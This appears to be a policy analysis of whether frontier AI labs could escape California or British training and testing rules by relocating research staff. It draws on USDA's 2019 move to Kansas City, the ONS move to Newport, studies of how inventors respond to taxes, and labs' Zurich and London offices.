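In February 2020, four months after the move, ERS and NIFA together had 211 permanent staff, enough to fill about a third of their 644 posts. Losing a few people in key jobs did a lot of damage. NIFA lost seven of its eight budget staff, and by the end of March 2020 it hadn't made a first payment on any of that year's 454 formula grants to universities and other institutions. In each of the three previous years, it had made first payments on at least a third of its formula grants by then. Both agencies also lost managers, and officials told GAO that this slowed hiring because too few people were left to help choose new staff.

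ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, which end in September. It prioritized its short-term market outlooks, which the law requires, and their number held steady. By the end of fiscal 2021, the number of research reports had returned to roughly its level before the move.

Counting reports may understate the damage, because an ERS research report can take two years, and economists who left in 2019 had probably done much of the work for reports that appeared in 2020. KSTP's *USDA relocations curtail ag research, farmer confidence* described the two agencies' work as smaller in scope as well as less frequent when they still had a combined 235 vacancies.

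The combined permanent staff fell from 561 in September 2018 to about 300 in July 2020, then recovered to 492 by September 2021 and 608 by June 2022. Replacing the lost staff therefore took between two and three years. Part of the recovery came from hiring people who didn't have to move. NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote jobs between August 2021 and May 2022, and its officials thought remote work had attracted more candidates. In April 2026, USDA (2026) announced that jobs it had sent to Kansas City in 2019, which had "since sprawled across the country", would return there.

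The agencies didn't recover their experience as quickly. In September 2021 they had only 134 employees with more than two years' service, so at most 24% of the 561 people employed three years earlier could still have been there. If staff had kept leaving at the fiscal 2018 rate of about 10% a year, a little over 70% would have remained. Some of the 134 had never been asked to move, because ERS kept 76 posts in Washington.

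Some groups of staff also left at higher rates than others. Black employees made up 47% of NIFA's staff before the move and 19% two years after it.

### USDA's second attempt

In 2026 USDA began a much larger relocation, from Washington to five regional hubs. In August it told a federal court that it had sent 725 letters and that 64% of the recipients had accepted, compared with 37% in July 2019. In Government Executive's *USDA employees dispute ‘inflated’ claim that most staff asked to relocate* (2026), staff and unions called the figure inflated because employees had to accept before they could apply for a hardship or medical exemption. Accepting also gave people time to look for another job in Washington, since those who refused were dismissed.

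The 2019 figures support the staff's objection. Fewer than half of those who had agreed in July to move were in Kansas City by the end of September, although USDA had asked some teams to stay longer in Washington. RFD News' *USDA Relocation Plans Raise Concerns Over Research Staffing* reports that 76% of members in the union's poll had no plans to relocate, but the union's estimate is no more neutral than USDA's.

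It may be a long time before anyone knows which figure is closer. In October a judge blocked USDA from moving about 2,600 employees while a lawsuit proceeds (Heckman, 2026, *A judge just put USDA’s employee relocation plans on ice*). In November Heckman reported that the judge had refused to lift the order.

A lab that asked its researchers whether they would move could get equally unreliable answers, because someone who planned to quit would have a good reason to say yes and keep being paid while looking for another job.

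### London to Newport

The ONS produces most of Britain's official economic statistics. After a government review in the mid-2000s recommended moving public jobs out of London, the ONS moved most of its London work to Newport, where it already had a large site. According to *ONS “needs to increase London presence” a decade after south Wales move* (Dunton, 2016), about 90% of its 1,000 London staff left the organisation, so only about 100 can have stayed.

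A smaller share of staff moved to Newport than to Kansas City, although Newport is roughly 140 miles from London and Kansas City is more than 900 miles from Washington. Once a new office is too far away for a daily commute, extra distance may not matter much. London staff also had many other employers to choose from, including the rest of the civil service.

In 2015 the government asked Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the country's economic statistics. In his interim report that December, he concluded that losing so much expertise had significantly harmed the ONS's work, though the harm was "not necessarily" permanent, according to the BBC's *Leaving London was bad for UK statistics, review says*. The damage was still visible more than eight years after the 2007 move.

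Bean's final report, in March 2016, proposed a new data science centre in Newport and a larger presence in London, but not a move back. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Annex 1*, which lists his recommendations, the London presence was meant to help the ONS work more closely with the people who use its figures. So the move to Newport had also put the statisticians farther from people they needed to talk to, a problem that hiring replacements there couldn't fix.

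Bean and his team based this judgement on 66 written submissions and more than 200 meetings, but they couldn't observe what the ONS would have been like if it had stayed. The ONS also faced tight budgets and an economy that was becoming harder to measure. Still, the Bank of England had warned in 2007 that losing skilled staff in the move could damage the statistics, so the explanation wasn't invented afterwards to excuse poor work.

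The ONS's recovery may look longer partly because Bean assessed the quality of its statistics, while GAO counted reports and the days taken to process a grant. An organisation can resume publishing on time well before its new staff know as much as the old ones did. A relocated lab might likewise keep releasing models that its former researchers had mostly developed, so outsiders might not notice the damage for a year or more.

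### Scientists who move to lower-tax states

Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, tracked "star" scientists through American patents filed between 1976 and 2010. Their stars were roughly the top 5% by number of recent patents. For each pair of states, they tested whether more stars moved from one to the other after a change in taxes made the destination more attractive. In simplified form:

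ln(movers / stayers) = η × ln(after-tax share in destination / after-tax share in origin) + fixed effects + error

The after-tax share is the fraction of income a person keeps. The long-run elasticity, η, was 1.8 for personal income tax and 1.9 for state corporate tax.

The elasticity of 1.8 applies to the flow of people who move, which is usually small. Suppose 1% of the stars in one state move to another each year. If the second state cuts taxes so that they would keep 10% more of their income there, the flow rises by about 19% (1.1^1.8 ≈ 1.19), to about 1.2% a year. The effect adds up if the tax difference lasts, but nearly everyone stays put in any given year.

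The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much California's taxes matter. California's top income tax rate is 13.3%, and Texas has no income tax. With a federal rate of 37%, someone keeps about 50 cents of an extra dollar in California and 63 cents in Texas, or 27% more. That difference would lead about one and a half times as many researchers to move from California to Texas as would move if taxes were equal. This probably overstates the effect, because these rates apply only to the top slice of a person's income. Most American frontier researchers work in California despite the tax.

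A tax change might coincide with something else that drives scientists away, such as a local recession. Moretti and Wilson found no sign that local innovative firms had been doing unusually well or badly in the years before taxes changed. They also compared states that tax companies differently. Some states tax a company according to how much of its staff, property and sales are in the state, so moving scientists away lowers its tax bill. Others count only sales, so moving scientists away saves almost nothing. In those states, corporate tax had no effect on where star scientists moved.

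That result supports the idea that what a safety rule covers matters more than how strict it is, though taxes and safety rules impose different kinds of burden.

The exact elasticities are less certain than the direction of the effect. In Moretti and Wilson's 2015 draft they were 1.6 for personal tax and 2.3 for corporate tax. The study also identifies inventors from patents, as Moretti's work on clusters did, so some of the problems Wiebe found with names might make inventors appear to move when they hadn't. Errors that split one city between several areas should matter less, since those areas are normally in the same state.

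Later work generally supports the finding that taxes affect where inventors live. A 2022 study by Ufuk Akcigit, John Grigsby, Tom Nicholas and Stefanie Stantcheva used American data from across the twentieth century and found that higher state taxes reduced the number of inventors in a state. This is separate evidence rather than a replication of Moretti and Wilson.

Among high earners in general, few move in response to a tax increase. After California raised its top tax rates by up to three percentage points in 2012, Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu estimated that an additional 0.8% of residents in the highest bracket left the state.

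### Inventors who move between countries

In a 2016 study, Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stantcheva used American and European patents since 1977 to track inventors' moves between eight rich countries. They concentrated on "superstar" inventors, the top 1%, because they were the most likely to pay the top tax rate. Comparing them with slightly less successful inventors in the same country helped separate the effect of the tax from anything else that made the country attractive that year.

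The elasticity was about 1 for foreign superstars and about 0.03 for those living in their home country. So if a country lets its top inventors keep 10% more of each dollar they earn, its number of foreign superstars rises by about 10% and its number of domestic superstars rises by about 0.3%.

Both numbers are relevant to a lab in San Francisco, where many researchers grew up abroad. These researchers have already moved a long way once and may be easier to persuade than colleagues with family nearby, although visas can make another move difficult. The American-born staff might behave more like the home-country inventors if the lab moved to London, but the study offers little evidence about how they would respond to a move within the United States.

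The study also found that inventors responded less to a country's taxes if their company did a larger share of its research there. People therefore seem more reluctant to leave a company's main research site. A lab that moved everyone at once might keep some of that attraction at its new location, but a small office elsewhere would have little of it.

Stantcheva and three co-authors warned in a 2020 review that these elasticities vary with the group, the size of the place and its other policies. People also respond more if their skills are equally useful everywhere, which is less true of someone whose next employer is likely to be in the Bay Area.

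The findings from the tax studies and the government moves are compatible. A tax change affects the small number of people who were already close to moving, and they can choose where to go. A relocation order also applies to people who own a home they love, care for a parent or have a partner with a good local job, and gives them only one destination. Researchers as a group can be sensitive to policy even if most would refuse to follow their employer to Kansas City.

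### How a frontier lab differs

If a lab with 500 researchers moved, about 125 would go with it at the Kansas City rate and 50 at the Newport rate. The actual number could differ a lot from either figure.

The main federal pay scale stopped at $166,500 in 2019, and USDA refused to add a relocation bonus. A frontier lab with 500 researchers could offer each of them $1 million to move. That would cost $500 million, slightly less than Anthropic spent on personnel in an average month in the first half of 2026. Such an offer should increase the share who go, but it would have less effect on people who have already made several million dollars and can afford to turn down another million.

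Lab employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned if they leave, which gives them another reason to move with the lab. This reason is stronger for recent hires with most of their shares still to earn, and weaker for long-serving researchers, whom the lab may need most. A rival can also offer to replace the shares an employee would lose. Once a lab's shares trade publicly, staff can sell the ones they own and leave with the money.

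**Age.** Lab researchers are probably younger than the staff of the two agencies, about three-quarters of whom were at least 40, but it isn't clear whether this would make them more or less likely to move. Younger people are less likely to have children at school or a house to sell, but people who can easily move house can often change jobs easily too. In the year to September 2019, the number of staff under 40 at ERS and NIFA fell by 34%, compared with 26% for those aged 40 and over. New hires and fortieth birthdays affect these figures slightly, and they don't show who eventually moved.

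**Treatment of staff.** USDA leaders told managers not to collect employees' views on the move, according to GAO. Some officials seemed to welcome the departures, and the acting White House chief of staff called the relocation "a wonderful way to streamline government". A lab that wanted to keep its people could consult them, give them a year's notice and find the new office first, which should persuade more of them to move.

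**Nearby rivals**, however, could give a lab's researchers a stronger reason to stay behind than ERS and NIFA staff had. Washington had other employers too, and some of the people who left the two agencies transferred to another part of USDA. But an agricultural economist who stayed in Washington might have had to accept a different kind of work, while a researcher who stayed in San Francisco could keep working on frontier models. Fewer people would have this reason to stay if the lab moved to New York or London, where some of the same employers have offices.

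## Four ways to move research work, compared

USDA and the ONS moved whole offices at once. A frontier lab could also move research by relocating a small core team, placing new hires elsewhere, or giving projects to an office it already has in another country.

None of these moves exempts a lab from a rule that covers everyone who sells to a state's residents, as most of SB 53 does. The table therefore compares the moves under a hypothetical rule requiring prior approval for training and testing in the state, which California doesn't have.

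| Move | Main cost | Time needed | What the rule would still cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relocate the whole research staff | Months of lost research, plus payments to those who go | One to three years | Nothing, once the last researchers have left |
| Relocate a core team | A divided lab that depends on a few people agreeing to go | Months | Training or testing by the staff who remain |
| Put new hires elsewhere | Little at first | Several years | The work of existing teams |
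| Shift projects to London | Handovers and an eight-hour time difference | Weeks, if London has the right people | Other projects, and any part of a shifted project still done in California |

What counts as training a model in California is unclear because the computers are often in other states. The rule would have to cover people who direct a training run from California, or it would miss most of the work. Labs would then have a reason to argue about who was directing each run.

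### Relocating everyone: an illustration

The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that a share a of the research staff accept the move and that the lab fills the vacancies at an even rate over a year. At the start, 1 − a of the posts are empty, and at the end none are. On average, half of 1 − a are empty during the year, so the lab loses

(1 − a)/2

of a year's research. It loses this once, while the cost of the rule recurs every year. Suppose complying with the rule would cost the lab five weeks of research a year.

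| Share who accept | Research lost by moving | Time until the move pays off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | about 21 weeks | 4.2 years |
| 40% | about 16 weeks | 3.1 years |
| 80% | about 5 weeks | 1 year |

At 40% acceptance, a lab would come out ahead in just over three years. It would have to believe that the rule would last that long and that the lab could withstand falling behind its rivals in the meantime. About a quarter of USDA's staff moved to Kansas City, and a lab with a similar acceptance rate would be close to the top row.

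Several of the table's assumptions favor the lab, including that it fills its posts in one year. A frontier lab should be able to hire faster than USDA's two agencies, which took about two and a half years, but one year is optimistic. If the lab took as long as they did, the loss at 40% acceptance would be 39 weeks, and the move would take almost eight years to make up for it.

The formula also omits cluster effects. If Moretti's elasticity were causal, which Wiebe's corrections put in doubt, a move from the Bay Area to New York would reduce output by about 7%, or 3.5 weeks a year. The lab would then gain only a net 1.5 weeks a year by escaping the rule, so it would need more than ten years to recover a 16-week loss. Even a small cluster effect matters because it recurs every year, as the rule's effect does.

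Researchers also aren't equally productive, and those with the best offers from rivals are the most likely to stay behind. If the 40% who moved had been doing only 25% of the research, the lab would lose about 20 weeks instead of 16, even if it replaced those who stayed with equally good people.

Moving may soon be easier than these estimates suggest, because they assume that people do the research. Axios reported that some researchers worry about losing bargaining power as AI systems automate more of the work of building new models. If AI systems did half of a lab's research and kept working during the move, the 16-week loss would fall to 8 weeks. The delay caused by the rule might not shrink at all, since it would hold up a training run for just as long whether people or AI systems designed the run. If that delay stayed at five weeks a year, moving would make up for the 8 lost weeks in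 about a year and a half.

### How small could a core team be?

Eight sources gave Reuters estimates ranging from a few dozen to around a thousand for the number of elite researchers across the industry whose work could determine whether a model succeeds or fails. Divided evenly among six labs, that would be about 6 to 170 people at each.

Sam Altman said companies were betting that a "medium-sized handful of people" would find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). But he also thought many thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, were capable of this kind of work. Meta was trying to hire his staff at the time, so he had a reason to say they were replaceable. If he was right, a lab that lost its best people in a move could eventually replace them, and a core team would matter less than it seems.

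Start-ups founded by people who left the big labs show what a small group can do. Mira Murati recruited 20 people from OpenAI before she announced Thinking Machines in February 2025, and the team soon grew to about 60, Reuters reported. In July 2026 the company released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens (roughly, pieces of words, images or sound). Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the model as "not the strongest overall model available today". On one leaderboard for building web applications, Inkling scored 1257, level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, while the leader scored 1333.

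A small group, perhaps larger than 60 people by then, went from launch to a good model in 17 months. That is impressive, but the model wasn't at the frontier. FutureSearch, which forecasts the progress of AI companies, looked at six such start-ups, including Thinking Machines and Ineffable Intelligence, and concluded that three of them were not on track to reach the frontier until the mid to late 2030s.

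Startup money isn't the main obstacle. The venture capital firm Radical Ventures counts more than 40 new labs that raised a total of $40 billion in three years. That averages about $1 billion each, but training a single frontier-sized model could soon cost nearly that much, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). A core team that moved with its employer would be much better placed because it would keep the employer's computers, income and unpublished results.

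But Thinking Machines is in San Francisco, so people could leave OpenAI for it without moving house. A core team in Miami would have to persuade every new recruit to move there.

A small team is also fragile. If three members of a 30-person core team refuse to move, the lab may lose the only people who understand part of the training process. In January 2026 Thinking Machines lost several people in a week, including Barret Zoph, a co-founder who returned to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) took the departures as a sign of how hard it is for new labs to compete with established ones, but acknowledged that Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had done better.

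Moving a core team might not be cheap either. Reuters reported that OpenAI offered a few top researchers bonuses of $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more to keep them from joining a rival. At that price, persuading 30 people to move would cost about $660 million, more than the $500 million needed to pay 500 researchers $1 million each.

The staff who stayed in California would also create a legal problem. They do much of the data preparation, software maintenance and testing that training a frontier model requires. If they kept doing this from San Francisco, the rule could still cover their part of the work. To escape the rule completely, the core team would need to do everything itself or with colleagues outside California, which is closer to founding a second lab than to moving a team.

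### How labs opened offices in Zurich

Labs that open a research office in a new city usually start with people who already live there. In late 2024 OpenAI hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from Google DeepMind's Zurich office and opened its own office there for them to lead, according to Greater Zurich Area, the region's promotion agency. OpenAI already had offices in London, Dublin, Paris and Brussels, but heise's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland* notes that they focused less on developing new technology.

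The three left for Meta in June 2025. Beyer said he would stay in Zurich, according to The Decoder. He had worked for three frontier AI companies in less than a year without leaving the city.

Anthropic did much the same. Neil Houlsby, who leads its Zurich office, had spent ten years at Google DeepMind (Davies 2025, *Anthropic poaches Google DeepMind talent to lead new European office*) and had lived in the Zurich region for more than ten years (Greater Zurich Area, *Anthropic in Greater Zurich*). His team started with multimodal training for Claude, so it did central research from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft hired three former Google researchers for its own new Zurich office in the same month that Anthropic announced Houlsby's appointment.

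Google's presence gave Zurich experienced researchers for other labs to hire, much as DeepMind's did in London. The city also has ETH Zurich, one of the world's best technical universities. Andreas Krause, who leads its AI centre, said a large share of the centre's graduates go to big technology companies (Netzwoche, *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz*, 2026). Some work in those companies' Swiss offices and others move to the United States.

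Zurich isn't a cheap alternative to California. In spring 2026, Anthropic advertised jobs there for AI engineers and researchers at 280,000 to 680,000 francs a year, while the average AI engineer in Switzerland earns about 113,600 (Benn 2026, *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich*). The office costs little by comparison. Anthropic has rented about 2,500 square metres, with room for about 150 people, for an estimated 2 million francs a year. That is about 13,000 francs per desk, less than 5% of the lowest advertised salary.

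Progress has been slow. In November 2026 about 20 people on LinkedIn said they worked on AI development for Anthropic in Zurich, and about half of them had joined in the previous six months, according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025). The new office should be ready in the first half of 2027, but Anthropic hasn't said how many people it wants there.

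These companies opened offices in Zurich to hire particular people who lived there. None appears to have chosen the city to escape a safety rule, but these offices can later take on work that a rule makes difficult in California.

### Growing elsewhere without leaving

A fast-growing lab can move most of its research out of a city without asking anyone to leave. Suppose a lab has 500 researchers, all in San Francisco, and its research staff grows by 50% a year, well below the recent growth rates at OpenAI and Anthropic. After three years it has about 1,690 researchers.

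| Share of growth placed elsewhere | Researchers in San Francisco after three years | San Francisco's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,690 | 100% |
| Half | 1,090 | 65% |
| All | 500 | 30% |

In the middle row, the San Francisco office more than doubles while over a third of the research goes elsewhere. California officials would see new leases, more jobs and higher tax revenue, and could reasonably conclude that their rules had driven nobody away.

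Anthropic's growth in Europe shows how hard it would be to detect a shift away from California. The company had nearly 200 people in all of Europe in November 2025, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic to open offices in Paris and Munich* (2025). By May 2026 it had about 200 in London alone and planned to triple its workforce outside the United States (Reuters' *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (2026)). Even tripling that workforce might not raise its share of the company's total staff, which grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

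Most of those jobs probably aren't in research. Reuters attributes the expansion to demand for Claude outside the United States. Anthropic said an earlier plan for more than 100 European jobs, mainly in Dublin and London, covered sales and business operations as well as engineering and research. A lab that opened an office to avoid a safety rule could also cite demand abroad, and that explanation might be partly true.

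The problems with hiring elsewhere build up more slowly. New researchers learn from experienced colleagues, most of whom would still be in San Francisco. If the lab sent experienced people to teach them, it would again have to ask people to relocate.

### Shifting projects between California and London

Handing a project to another office is the quickest of the four moves, because the researchers are already there. A manager could assign a training run to London in an afternoon, but the London team would need longer to learn how to carry it out.

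How much work a lab could shift depends on who is in its London office. Google DeepMind could probably move whole research programmes between London and the Bay Area in either direction. In early 2026 the London teams of OpenAI and Anthropic were too small or too specialised to take over their companies' main training runs. Both teams are expanding, and each experienced researcher they add makes a later shift easier.

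London staff might also need help from people in San Francisco who had worked on the project. A rule on work done in California could cover that help, and handing over the project without it would take longer. The lab would also have to follow any British rule on training or testing, so it would gain nothing from the move if that rule was as strict as California's.

### Do California and Britain have leverage?

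Clustering arguably gives the Bay Area and London leverage over labs because the researchers already work there. A lab that tried to move them would lose months of research, and its rivals could hire everyone who refused to go. Moving a core team would require the people who have the best offers to stay, and no new site could replace San Francisco or London within a year or two. California and Britain could therefore regulate training and testing directly, before a model has any customers, and a lab would lose less by complying than by leaving. Few other governments could do this, because so little frontier research happens on their territory.

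Someone who expects drift could accept all of that and still think the leverage is temporary. If a lab grows 50% a year, about 70% of the research posts it will have in three years don't exist yet. The lab can decide where to put them one team at a time, without threatening anyone or announcing a departure. The stricter the rule, the more of those posts the lab would put elsewhere. The government would see no exodus and might keep tightening the rule until most of the research was beyond its reach.

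Over two or three years the argument for leverage is more convincing, since a lab can't do much without its existing staff. Over ten years drift seems the more serious problem, but how serious depends on whether new hires will work outside the main clusters. The slow growth of Anthropic's Zurich office is mildly reassuring for California. Zurich has an excellent university and several rival labs, and Anthropic offered pay of up to six times the Swiss average, yet it had only about 20 developers there almost two years after announcing who would lead the office, though it may not have wanted more. Offices in New York, Seattle or London could grow much faster, because those cities have more people to hire.

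California and Britain could detect drift by requiring labs to report their research headcount at each site every year. This would cost a lab almost nothing and would show a shift in new hiring long before any office closed.

### What common rules would close off

If California and Britain had the same rule on training and testing, a lab could not escape it by transferring projects between its San Francisco and London offices. Such a transfer is the only one of the four moves that could work within weeks, so a shared rule would have an effect even if other countries did nothing.

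They would also make London less useful as a destination for a core team or a full relocation, though researchers would probably be more willing to move there than to a city without other labs. A lab that still wanted to escape would have to choose somewhere its staff liked less, and fewer would agree to move.

A lab could still move research to New York, Seattle, Zurich or anywhere else it could persuade people to work. Building a large research site in most of these places would take years, which would give other governments time to decide whether they wanted the research on the same terms or would rather attract it with weaker rules.

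The two laws would need to cover the same work, though their wording could differ. If California required approval for training and testing while Britain required it only for training, labs could test their models in London. Each government could accept the other's approvals so labs applied only once, but labs would then choose the more lenient regulator unless both used the same standard.

A US state can't make a treaty with Britain, but it can pass a law that matches a British one. California linked its carbon market to Quebec's in 2014 in roughly this way, and a federal court upheld the arrangement in 2020 after the Trump administration sued. Congress could still override a California law that matched Britain's. Britain would then have the only strict rule, and labs with offices in both places could move the affected projects to San Francisco.

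Common rules also have a disadvantage. If only California had a slow approval process, projects would go to London, which would alert California's government to the problem. If both places had the same slow process, that warning would disappear, and labs would have a stronger reason to build up research somewhere else. The two governments could reduce this risk by publishing how long each approval takes and by starting with a rule that delays labs by days instead of weeks.
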